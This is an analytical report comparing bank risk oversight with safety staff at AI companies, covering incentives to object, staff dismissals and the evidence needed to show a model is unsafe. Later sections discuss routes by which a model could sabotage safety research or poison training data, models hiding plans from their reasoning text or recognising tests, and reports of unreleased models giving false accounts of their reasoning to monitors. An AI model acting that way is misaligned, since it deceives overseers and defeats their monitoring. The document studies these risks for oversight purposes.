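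Aebi and colleagues found no benefit from giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board, either in the group of 85 banks or in a larger sample of 372. Merely having a risk committee didn't help either. In the smaller group, banks with a committee that seldom met did worse than banks without one, but each extra meeting a year went with a stock return about five percentage points higher. If these estimates are right, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year for its bank to match those without one, and the average committee met about four times. Frequent meetings may help directors catch problems, or directors who already care about risk may meet more often.

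### When the law requires the post

A cleaner test would change the risk function for reasons unrelated to a bank's own attitude to risk. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the crisis, came close to this. It became law in July 2010 and led to two requirements with deadlines in 2015. Listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee.

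*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law forced to create risk posts and committees with banks that already had them. If the posts and committees worked, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to create them. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a calmer economy. The study left out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance.

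The researchers compared 14 banks that had to create or upgrade a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Risk, measured by how much share prices moved from day to day, fell in both groups after 2010, and the mandated committees made no significant difference. Risk at the banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer rose by 23% relative to the comparison banks, which was the opposite of what lawmakers intended.

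That figure deserves little trust. It comes from comparing four banks that lacked a chief risk officer with 19 that had one. The 19 had also been more volatile in 2008 and 2009, so their risk had further to fall afterwards, which made the other four look worse. When the researchers removed those two years, the effect disappeared.

They also compared banks just above the $10 billion asset threshold with banks just below it, which should otherwise be similar, and found no sudden change in risk at the threshold. Too few banks had assets close to $50 billion to test the effect of chief risk officers in the same way.

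Both designs handle the problem of the cautious bank better than the earlier studies, because the law determined which banks had to change. But they could easily miss a real benefit. With 14 banks in one group and four in the other, ordinary fluctuations could hide a moderate reduction in risk. Dodd-Frank also introduced stress tests and trading restrictions, which may have affected the groups differently. The United States had no banking crisis from 2011 to 2015, so the researchers could not observe whether the new officers and committees would have helped in one.

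Later research on board risk committees, using data from 2003 to 2018, reached a similar conclusion about committees that the law required. It also found that, during the crisis, banks with a risk committee did no better than banks without one. Their share prices were no steadier, their losses on the worst days were no smaller, they had no fewer impaired assets, and their return on assets was lower. Because these banks had chosen whether to have a committee, the researchers modelled why a bank creates one. Large and complex banks were more likely to have a committee before the law required it, as were banks with less capital and fewer financial experts on the board. The banks that most need a committee may therefore be the ones that create it, which would make committees look less useful than they are.

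The same researchers compared voluntary committees with mandated ones. Risk did not fall at banks that created a committee only because the law required it. Banks that had chosen to create one had lower tail risk but more volatile shares overall. Banks whose voluntary committees had more risk expertise had fewer impaired assets and earned more for the risk they took. In interviews, 14 committee chairs stressed direct access to senior risk staff and complained that regulatory compliance took up much of their time. The comparison does not show that volunteering caused the better results, since banks that want a committee of experts probably differ in other ways from banks that create one only because they must.

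### Does standing matter more than the title?

Risk managers may reduce risk only when they have real standing in the bank, not just a required title. Ellul and Yerramilli had considered that banks might appoint risk managers without real power just to satisfy supervisors. Balasubramanyan and colleagues offered the same explanation for their results, although they wondered how likely it was at banks under such close supervision. They also cited Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer and attributed this to "moral licensing", the tendency to take more liberties after doing something responsible.

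However, some of the studies look at how much standing a risk function has, while others look at whether the bank has one. They also differ in whether the banks chose their arrangements or the law imposed them.

| | The bank chose it | The law required it |
|---|---|---|
| **A post or committee exists** | Little or no clear benefit in the crisis | No reliable fall in risk |
| **It has high standing** | Better crisis results for banks with high index scores or a risk officer who reported to the board | No direct test |

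The bottom right-hand cell matters most for policy. No study here shows what happens when a reluctant bank has to give its risk officer high rank, good pay and a direct route to the board. Dodd-Frank required a reporting line to the board's committee, but the researchers could not tell from public filings whether risk officers had one. If high standing works only where the board already wants to hear bad news, requiring it might achieve as little as requiring the title alone.

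The top left-hand cell supports the conclusion more strongly because it holds choice constant. Banks that had chosen to have a risk committee did no better in the crisis, but those with active and experienced committees did. Standing does not fully describe what helped, since Aebi and colleagues found no benefit from a seat on the executive board, which is a mark of high rank. A direct line to the board and a committee that met often were more promising, and both concern access as much as seniority.

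### How far the evidence carries to AI companies

These studies recorded a risk officer's pay or reporting line and the bank's later losses, but not whether the officer had opposed a particular loan or trade, or whether anyone had listened. A bank's results in a crisis also reflect thousands of separate decisions, whereas an AI release is a single decision. A risk function that improves the average loan might still fail to change the most important decision. The bank data therefore support effective challenge only indirectly, and a record of decisions that changed after a risk officer objected would be better evidence.

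Most of the outcomes also measure harm to the bank and its shareholders. They have more reason to welcome caution than an AI company whose model mainly endangers outsiders, so the same high rank might achieve less for AI safety staff than for a bank's risk officer. Part of the apparent benefit of a high index score may also come from bank examiners' support for risk officers.

The weak results for titles and committees probably carry over better to AI companies. A company can create a post without giving its holder any power, and can do so more easily when no supervisor checks. A law requiring every AI developer to appoint a chief safety officer could, like the Dodd-Frank requirement, produce full compliance and no measurable change. For the same reason, the existence of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is weak evidence of its influence. Better evidence would be how often it meets,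 what its members know about AI, and whether it hears directly from safety staff.

None of the index's six components measures the formal power to approve deployment decisions, which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has and a well-paid bank risk officer may not. An index for AI companies should include that power, along with the safety chief's rank, relative pay and route to the board. Researchers would then need to compare the index with an outcome. Share prices would be a poor choice because so much of the harm falls on people other than shareholders. The number of serious flaws that outsiders find after each release would be better, if companies reported it consistently. But with only a handful of leading developers, it would take many releases to distinguish a pattern from chance.

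## Incentives: what it costs safety staff to object

A risk officer with high rank and a direct line to the board can still say nothing. The incentive to object is the difference between what a person expects to gain by objecting and what they expect to lose. An objector may lose a bonus, shares, a promotion or their job, along with the goodwill of colleagues who have worked for months towards a launch, and they bear nearly all of these losses themselves. The possible gains are professional pride, sometimes a reputation for good judgement, and a safer release, which mostly benefits other people.

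### Pay and shares

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors addressed how banks pay risk and control staff. The Financial Stability Forum, an international group of supervisors, central banks and finance ministries, published its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* in 2009. It wanted banks to pay these staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and well enough to reflect the importance of their work. US agencies gave similar advice in 2010. If a credit officer's bonus rises with the profits of the property lending division, every property loan she rejects cuts her pay. Under the principles, her bonus would depend on how well she reviews loans.

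The rule covers the business area, not the whole bank, so a risk officer may still own shares in her employer. At a large bank with many lines of business, one rejected loan hardly moves the share price. An AI company may depend on a few models for most of its income, so safety staff who own its shares have a financial stake in the products they review.

An employee's financial stake in an AI company can be large. Fortune (2026) reported that established AI companies were using cash packages in the high six and seven figures to attract and keep top researchers, and that some also offered large stock options. Employees usually earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting, and normally lose any unvested shares if they leave early. OpenAI and Anthropic are planning very large share offerings, so an employee dismissed now might lose shares shortly before they become easy to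 sell.

Shares can also encourage caution, because staff who own them lose money if a release ruins the company. But shares give staff no financial reason to worry about harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for.

### The price of one objection

Suppose a safety researcher has $2 million of unvested equity and believes that objecting to a release carries a 10% chance of losing her job. The expected cost of objecting is $200,000. If money were her only reason for silence, she would object when:

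*chance of success × value of success > chance of dismissal × equity lost*

The value of success is what changing the release is worth to the objecting employee personally, which may be far less than it is worth to society. If she has a 5% chance of changing the decision, she must value success at more than $4 million for objecting to be worthwhile. At 20%, the threshold falls to $1 million.

| Chance that the objection succeeds | Value needed at a 10% risk of dismissal | Value needed at a 20% risk of dismissal |
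|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $40 million |
| 5% | $4 million | $8 million |
| 20% | $1 million | $2 million |
| 50% | $400,000 | $800,000 |

Being ignored can therefore silence staff even if the risk of dismissal stays the same and nobody threatens them.

In this example, the risk of forfeiting her shares deters the researcher much more than the risk of lowering their value. If delaying the launch cut the company's value by 1%, her stake would fall by $20,000. With a 5% chance of winning the argument, her expected loss from the delay would be $1,000, compared with $200,000 from the risk of dismissal. Owning shares may still affect her judgement earlier, when she decides whether an ambiguous test result is a problem.

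The example leaves out some costs. Objecting is more likely to delay a promotion than to end a career, and a 40% chance of losing a promotion worth $300,000 would add $120,000 to the expected cost. But a researcher who can quickly find another job loses less. If a rival offered her $1.5 million in new shares, her net loss would be $500,000 and the expected cost only $50,000. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024 and joined Anthropic. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". A good outside offer lowers the expected cost of objecting but also makes it easier to leave, and a company whose critics leave has fewer people to challenge the next release.

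### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore ran the regulatory risk department at HBOS, a British bank, which checked whether the bank followed its regulator's rules. In evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009, Moore said he had warned HBOS that it was growing too fast, that its culture discouraged challenge and that it was a danger to its customers and to financial stability. He also said that he had told the board to slow down and that the finance chief had kept this from being properly recorded in the minutes.

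James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed Moore in late 2004. The bank described the dismissal as part of a reorganisation, and Crosby later denied any wrongdoing. Moore said that he was dismissed for doing his job properly, and that his successor came from sales and had never managed risk.

HBOS asked its auditor, KPMG, to investigate Moore's allegations. KPMG rejected them in 2005, and the regulator, the Financial Services Authority, accepted KPMG's conclusions. Those conclusions may have been right, but KPMG had a valuable client to lose, and an investigator with no other business at HBOS would have been more convincing. Moore settled his legal claim against the bank and accepted a confidentiality clause, which he broke when he gave evidence to Parliament.

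By then HBOS had come close to collapse and needed a government rescue and a takeover by Lloyds TSB. In *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called the bank's risk function a cardinal weakness. It found that the function had lower status than the lending divisions, and that successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk management and knew their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. The commission concluded that the bank's leaders had designed the function to be weak, and it blamed Crosby and his successor, Andy Hornby.

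The finding about promotion matters most here. A risk director who hopes to run a lending division in two years has good reason not to anger the people who run it now, even if nobody threatens him. An AI company creates the same problem if its successful safety staff usually move up to lead product teams.

The incentives were uneven. Moore lost his job about four years before the bank failed, while Crosby gave up his knighthood and part of his pension only in 2013, after the commission had reported. The collapse does not prove Moore right on every point, because his department dealt largely with compliance and how the bank sold its products, whereas the biggest losses came from lending to companies, much of it secured on property. The commission's findings also do not settle why Crosby dismissed him.

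### OpenAI's exit agreements

Leaders have some reason to take a safety researcher seriously if she could resign and criticise them in public. Until 2024, OpenAI made this option extremely expensive.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity. Much of that equity took the form of profit participation units, which are contractual claims on the company's future profits rather than ordinary shares. This gave OpenAI more room to argue that it could cancel them.

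This changes the calculation above. An employee who objects risks being dismissed and losing unvested shares, but one with $3 million of vested equity who refused to sign the exit papers, to keep the right to speak, could lose all of that equity. Even someone who expected to stay for years had reason to consider this before starting a serious dispute, because they might end up being asked to sign.

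Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He said the equity he was giving up by refusing made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Other departing employees did sign.

After Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units and released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. OpenAI plausibly never carried out the threat to cancel equity, but the threat could still have kept employees quiet if they believed it.

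The withdrawal removed an unusually strong financial penalty, but it did not protect unvested equity, future promotions or access to colleagues' work. In August 2024, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left, and that Kokotajlo spoke of a "chilling effect".

### The dispute over adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside advisers on well-being and AI.

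The advisers unanimously opposed the plan when they met company representatives in January 2026, after OpenAI had told them it was going ahead despite their doubts. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's reporting, said they mainly feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get into sexual chats. At one point OpenAI's age-prediction system was mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time, enough to let through millions of the roughly 100 million under-18s who used ChatGPT each week. Staff also worried about compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme material.

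Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy, had similar objections. She told colleagues that adult mode could harm users, that OpenAI could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers, and that its measures against child exploitation material were too weak. The company dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal report, which Mint carried as *OpenAI executive who opposed 'adult mode' fired for sexual discrimination*. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

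Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. She opposed the feature before the company dismissed her, but that alone does not show that her opposition caused the dismissal. Several other employees also expressed concerns about adult mode, and the reports do not mention the company dismissing any of them. Her former colleagues may not know the full story either, but if they think she lost her job for opposing the chief executive's plan, the dismissal will discourage them from objecting even if OpenAI's account is true.

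In March 2026, OpenAI postponed adult mode without giving a new date, though it still intended to release the feature. The company said it was putting other products first. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. The objections therefore seem to have helped delay the release, although the error rate might have forced a delay anyway.

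In an earlier dispute on the same subject, in 2024, some OpenAI employees and executives suggested a range of pornographic products, and others replied that the company was already struggling to protect users' mental health. OpenAI did not pursue the ideas, Hindustan Times also reported. Those objectors were arguing with some of their colleagues, while objectors in 2025 faced a plan that the chief executive had publicly announced and defended as a way to "treat adult users like adults". He had also suggested that it would increase growth and revenue. Opposing such a plan is riskier for a person's career and less likely to work.

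### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They had been urging the company not to adopt designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach.

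OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Wang said the company gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three denied sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denied leaking any to the press.

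In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Korbak gave a different account in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said the company told him only verbally that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details, although talking to METR was part of his work.

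The company has real secrets to protect. Later in October, US prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI may also have evidence about the three researchers that it cannot publish without revealing private employment matters or the secrets themselves. But if colleagues don't know what got the researchers fired, they may avoid anything that could have been the reason, including useful conversations with outside testers. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear he describes would be reasonable. In the example above, a researcher whose estimate of the risk of dismissal rises from 10% to 20% must value success twice as highly before she objects.

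Without reversing the dismissals, OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators and through which channels. Korbak has asked for such rules. They would also protect confidential information, because staff could no longer claim they did not know the limits.

The dispute resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company had earlier formally warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. Employees who remember that dispute will probably find it harder to accept the company's account of the second, though two similar disputes do not establish a policy of retaliation.

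### Pressure to keep up with rivals

Most employees who object to a release keep their jobs. Fear of being fired discourages staff less often than the belief that the company will go ahead anyway because a competitor is close behind.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, published in November 2026, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices. They said that staff had warned top leaders and the board, starting before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, that outsiders could obtain sensitive information too easily. Some staff became convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme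 was working.

In August 2026, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, one of the sources said. The move came almost four years after the first warnings and one month after the Hugging Face breach. The warnings may have made management more receptive, but the breach probably did more to persuade them. An employee who had spent those years writing memos would have had little reason to think they worked.

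The dispute was about protecting the company's secrets, not about whether a particular model was safe to release. But extra security can also slow development, so leaders who think every delay helps a rival will respond to requests for it much as they respond to requests to delay a release.

Leaders also influence whose advice colleagues respect. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes an interview in which Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit with much of traditional AI safety. An ambitious employee could reasonably conclude that belonging to that school of thought will not help her get promoted, even though Altman threatened nobody and a chief executive should be free to disagree with it.

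### Are safety staff less moved by money?

Many safety researchers took their jobs because they believe AI could cause a catastrophe. If they would give up a few million dollars to prevent one, the worked example exaggerates the power of equity. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's wealth. Some OpenAI staff kept warning about security for years with little sign of success, contrary to what the example predicts for people who expect to be ignored.

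Safety staff who place a higher value on changing a release will object at lower odds of success, but only up to a point. If objecting has an expected cost of $200,000, someone who values the change at $10 million will object at a 5% chance of success. A colleague who values it at $3 million will stay silent, because the expected benefit is only $150,000. The first person will also stop objecting once the chance of success falls below 2%.

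A strong sense of mission also gives safety staff a reason to stay silent. If the company dismisses a researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe, she loses both her equity and her chance to influence later, more dangerous releases. Even if she doesn't care about money, an objection with a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting her dismissed is worth making only if changing this release matters more than twice as much as all the good she could otherwise do by staying. Caring more about the mission does not change that ratio, because it raises the value of both. She can sincerely decide every year to save her influence for a more important release, and so never use it.

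Some employees believe the world will be safer if their own company, rather than a careless rival, builds the most capable AI. This gives them an unselfish reason to favour a fast launch, which also raises the value of their shares. They may be right, but neither they nor their colleagues can easily tell how much the shares affected their judgement.

Departures make the problem worse over time. The people most willing to give up money for their beliefs are often the first to resign when they lose an argument. Those who remain may be more patient, less worried or more attached to their equity. A company that hires idealists can therefore end up with a safety team whose members are careful about their own careers.

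Changing when safety staff can lose their pay would be better than paying them less, because high pay may help give a safety team standing, as it may have done for bank risk officers. A company could give safety staff more cash and fewer shares, base their bonuses on the quality of their reviews, and let their equity vest at once if it dismisses them for any reason other than serious misconduct. That last protection would leave the researcher in the example with almost no equity at risk when she objected.

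The protection would then depend mostly on how the exception for misconduct is applied. HBOS said it had reorganised, and OpenAI alleged misconduct by Beiermeister and the three researchers. An employee will reasonably doubt the protection if the executives whose plans she opposed also decide whether she committed misconduct. Someone independent of those executives would have to decide, and the employee would have to know this before she objected.

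## Competence: the skill and evidence to show that a model is unsafe

Competence is the ability to find a flaw in a model and demonstrate it to a sceptical decision-maker. A safety researcher who is protected from dismissal can still lose the argument if she has only an uneasy feeling about the model, as some testers had about an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

Showing that a model is unsafe takes technical skill, knowledge of the product and judgement about severity, and a person can be strong in one and weak in another. Suppose a tester sees an AI agent delete a file it should have left alone. Technical skill lets her reproduce the deletion and estimate how often it happens. Someone who knows the product can tell her whether customers will connect the agent to the only copy of their records. She must then judge whether the flaw justifies a delay or can wait for next month's list of 50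 repairs, and even an excellent engineer can get this wrong.

### What Credit Suisse's risk staff saw

Archegos Capital Management was the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. When it defaulted in March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated the loss for a committee of the bank's board. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) uses more than 80 interviews to show what the risk staff knew and when.

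Archegos bet on share prices largely through swaps, contracts in which the bank pays the client when a share rises and the client pays the bank when it falls. The client deposits money, called margin, to protect the bank in case the client can't pay. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut Archegos's standard margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The margin was fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller share of a position as the shares rose. On a $100 million position, the bank would hold $7.5 million. If the shares doubled in value, that would be only 3.75% of the position.

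The trading business's own risk unit, in the first line, dealt with the client every day. A separate credit risk department, in the second line, set limits on how much the bank could lose. One limit was $20 million in estimated potential losses, leaving out the most extreme cases. By August 2020, the estimate for Archegos was just under $530 million. Another limit was a $250 million loss in a simulated market crash, and in July the simulated loss was $828 million.

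Staff in both departments discounted the first breach because the bank had changed the formula in January and they distrusted the new numbers. The business then asked for a milder version of the simulation, in which shares in developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%. The credit risk department agreed, but Archegos exceeded the limit in that version too.

### Inexperience and turnover

The head of the business's risk unit died in an accident in February 2020. His superiors replaced him with a sales and marketing executive who had handled the Archegos account for several years and had never worked in risk. The new head learned the job mostly from people junior to him. Experienced colleagues had already left. One analyst now covered about 100 clients, up from 15 to 20 in his previous role.

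In September 2020, the credit risk analyst responsible for Archegos told his supervisor that the unit was too thinly staffed to rely on. He wrote that everyone he would "trust to have a backbone" had gone. His supervisor agreed that the unit was not managing the Archegos risk properly. They raised the matter with the unit again, and it said it was making progress.

The analyst's department had similar problems. Of the 94 managing directors in the bank's risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, and about 80% of the new managing directors were internal promotions. The US team that monitored hedge funds was often behind on its annual credit reviews and on investigating breaches. Its main system showed each client's total holdings but not the individual positions, so the team had to ask the business for those.

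Inexperience made the danger harder to recognise and to argue about. A newly promoted manager may know that a margin is too low but have seen too few defaults to insist on a higher one when a trader warns that the client will leave.

### Failing to understand and failing to press

The risk staff failed to understand the danger in Archegos's bets on a few shares through several banks. Archegos told the credit risk department that it held similar positions with its other banks and that they charged higher margins. This should have worried the department, because several banks might have to sell the same shares at once. The analyst recognized this danger in February 2021 and warned his superiors, but the department did not raise it at the decisive committee meeting in March.

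The standard crash simulation also understated the danger because it assumed that all share prices in a region would fall together, which made Archegos's bets against the whole market appear to offset its bets on a handful of companies. In early March 2021, Archegos had about $21 billion in swaps, and its bets on rising prices exceeded its bets on falling prices by $7.3 billion. That implies about $14.2 billion in bets on rises and $6.9 billion in bets on falls. Archegos would lose about $2.2 billion if every price fell by 30%, but about $4.2 billion if the fall hit only the shares it expected to rise. This rough calculation needs only two totals, so the lack of detailed data does not fully explain why nobody showed it to senior managers.

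The failure to press is clearest in the extra margin that people at the bank considered or requested in the weeks before the default.

| Extra margin | Amount |
|---|---|
| Needed under the rules for Archegos's ordinary share account | $3 billion |
| Needed at once under the written proposal sent on 24 February | About $1.3 billion |
| Suggested by the credit risk department in February | $1 billion |
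| Requested by the business in February | $750 million |
| Agreed by Archegos, largely by reclassifying money already at the bank | $500 million |
| Fallback request set by a senior committee on 8 March | $250 million |
| Collected from that fallback request | Nothing |

The investigators found no evidence that the head of the business's risk unit had told the credit risk department about the $3 billion figure. But the department knew its own figure and accepted half of it. It also knew about the breaches but set no deadline for ending them. It argued for a temporary increase in one of the bank's risk limits because a sudden rise in margin might drive Archegos away. Between 11 and 19 March, Archegos asked the bank to return $2.4 billion of spare margin while ignoring the bank's proposal. Both risk teams gave the approval that the payments required.

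The Credit Suisse report has an obvious bias, since a committee of directors commissioned it and it found that nobody had warned the board. The breaches also look more decisive in hindsight than they probably did at the time, among hundreds of others at the bank, and Archegos probably misled the bank about the size of its positions. Still, the analyst's emails and the margin requests, which date from before the collapse, show that a junior person found much of the problem, while people with the authority to act either did not understand it or did not insist.

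### Anthropic's pilot risk report

An AI developer can ask for this kind of argument in writing. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage human work, meaning act on its own and against people's intentions in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then examined nine routes to harm, such as tampering with safety research or poisoning the training data of a later model.

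Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which was separate from the report's authors, and METR both wrote reviews of the report. Both could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that the internal team had checked the facts and done its own analysis of many results. The team disagreed with some of the report's framing but accepted the conclusion.

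METR also agreed that the risk was low, but it found weak steps in the argument. Anthropic had reasoned that a scheming model would reveal its plans in its reasoning text, the notes a model writes while working on a problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) countered that a model could learn during training to pursue a bad goal without writing about it. METR thought Opus 4 might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence of safety than Anthropic claimed. Anthropic had also not explained how difficult it would be, given the company's precautions, for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data there.

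One of METR's questions exposed a factual error. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other bad behaviour in its reasoning text. If it had, the absence of such writing might only mean that the model had learned to leave it out. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It blamed miscommunication among its staff, revised parts of the report and said that the work with METR had sped up changes to its training.

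Other objections led to revisions. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor, some of them new. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern. They thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

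The reviewers clearly had the skill to find errors and get them fixed. But Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May, five months before it published the report, so nobody had to delay a launch to satisfy them. Their agreement with the conclusion is also a weak test of the process, because the model's limited abilities made the conclusion fairly easy to accept. The same process may work much less well when the model is strong and a rival is about to launch.

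Most of the work went into learning how the company operated. Bowman said the report took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. His team asked who would notice if the model did something odd, whom that person would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. They found that a file-permission problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the nine routes to harm. Even a very skilled tester with access only to the model would have missed it.

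Anthropic continued the practice in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. For the later review, METR saw five passages missing from the public text, read a draft of the internal team's review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The new report mattered more than the pilot because Anthropic prepared it to comply with its own policy. But the company planned to publish it shortly after launching the model, so METR's criticism could improve the report and later safeguards, not change the launch decision.

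### Who has to prove what

METR's doubts about the reasoning text weakened Anthropic's argument without showing that Opus 4 was dangerous. Many objections are like this. They are a reason to delay release if the developer must prove that the model is safe, but they matter little if safety staff must prove that it is dangerous.

Suppose one in ten new models has a serious flaw, and the company's tests catch half of the flawed models and never fail a sound one. A model that passes has about a 5% chance of being flawed. If staff must prove that the model is dangerous, they have no case, so the launch goes ahead. If the burden is on the product team to prove safety, it has to explain why a 5% chance is acceptable or pay for better tests. Tests that catch 90% of flawed models would reduce the chance to about 1%.

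The burden of proof affects who wants good testing. A product team that can launch unless somebody finds a flaw gains nothing from more thorough testing. If the same team has to show that the model is safe, it has a reason to give testers more time and better tools.

Putting the burden on the developer is not always right, because delay has costs too. If a delay would let the company find and fix any flaw, it is worthwhile when:

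*chance of a serious flaw × harm from the flaw > cost of delay*

If a model has a 5% chance of a flaw and delaying its release costs $20 million, waiting makes sense when the flaw would cause more than $400 million in harm. A model that might break into well-protected systems could easily cause that much harm, but clumsy writing in a chatbot could not, so it would make sense to reserve the stricter rule for severe dangers. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026, when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical rating.

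The usual way to put the burden of proof on a developer is to require a safety case, which, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), must show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. This makes the work of safety staff easier, because they only need to find a gap in the developer's argument. But the developer chooses which evidence to present, and nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm. Bowman preferred to call Anthropic's document a "risk report" because AI developers lack the failure statistics behind safety cases in other industries. If a company demands a standard of proof that no model can meet, its reviewers will probably accept weak arguments so that it can launch anything at all.

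### OpenAI's requirements in autumn 2026

OpenAI has moved some of the burden onto its developers, especially during training. In late September 2026, it called for safety-case documentation during reinforcement learning. According to Infobae, OpenAI said on 18 November that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, meaning behaviour that respects the goals and limits people have set.

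The stricter policy did not stop all launches. Exame (2026) reported that OpenAI had released two models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol, the day before the November statement. Both models may have met the new standard comfortably, but neither Infobae nor Exame mentions how much evidence is enough or who can declare it insufficient. Without a threshold, a product team can add one more test result and call the evidence stronger. Safety staff would benefit most if OpenAI set the standard before anyone saw the results and let safety staff reject a case that fell short.

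### When the model's own account is unreliable

Infobae reported in November 2026 that, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Axios, some unreleased models gave false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. If this is true, safety staff would lose some of their most persuasive evidence. An executive can understand a model's written plan to cheat on a test without training in statistics. If the model writes an innocent explanation instead, staff have to infer its intentions from its actions, which a sceptical executive can dismiss as an ordinary mistake.

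Deception would also make a passed test less informative. If tests caught only 10% of flawed models because the rest hid their flaws, a pass in the earlier example would reduce the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 9%. Staff who had to prove danger would usually fail, even though the company had learned almost nothing about the model from the test. If the developer had to prove safety instead, that lack of knowledge would delay the release.

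Staff would then need evidence that doesn't rely on the model's explanation, such as records of the files it opened and the commands it ran. They would also need to know how often their monitors miss problems. METR suggested that Anthropic test its monitors on models with a deliberately built-in flaw or on incidents people had already identified. If a monitor caught 45 of 50 known cases, an executive would have some reason to trust it when it flags nothing in a new model, though less if the new model hides problems better than the tested ones did.

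### Are the best judges too close to the builders?

People who understand a model well enough to judge it often helped build it or work with those who did. They may like the builders, share their assumptions and want the project to succeed. Replacing them with complete outsiders would make the review more independent, but the outsiders might not know what to look for.

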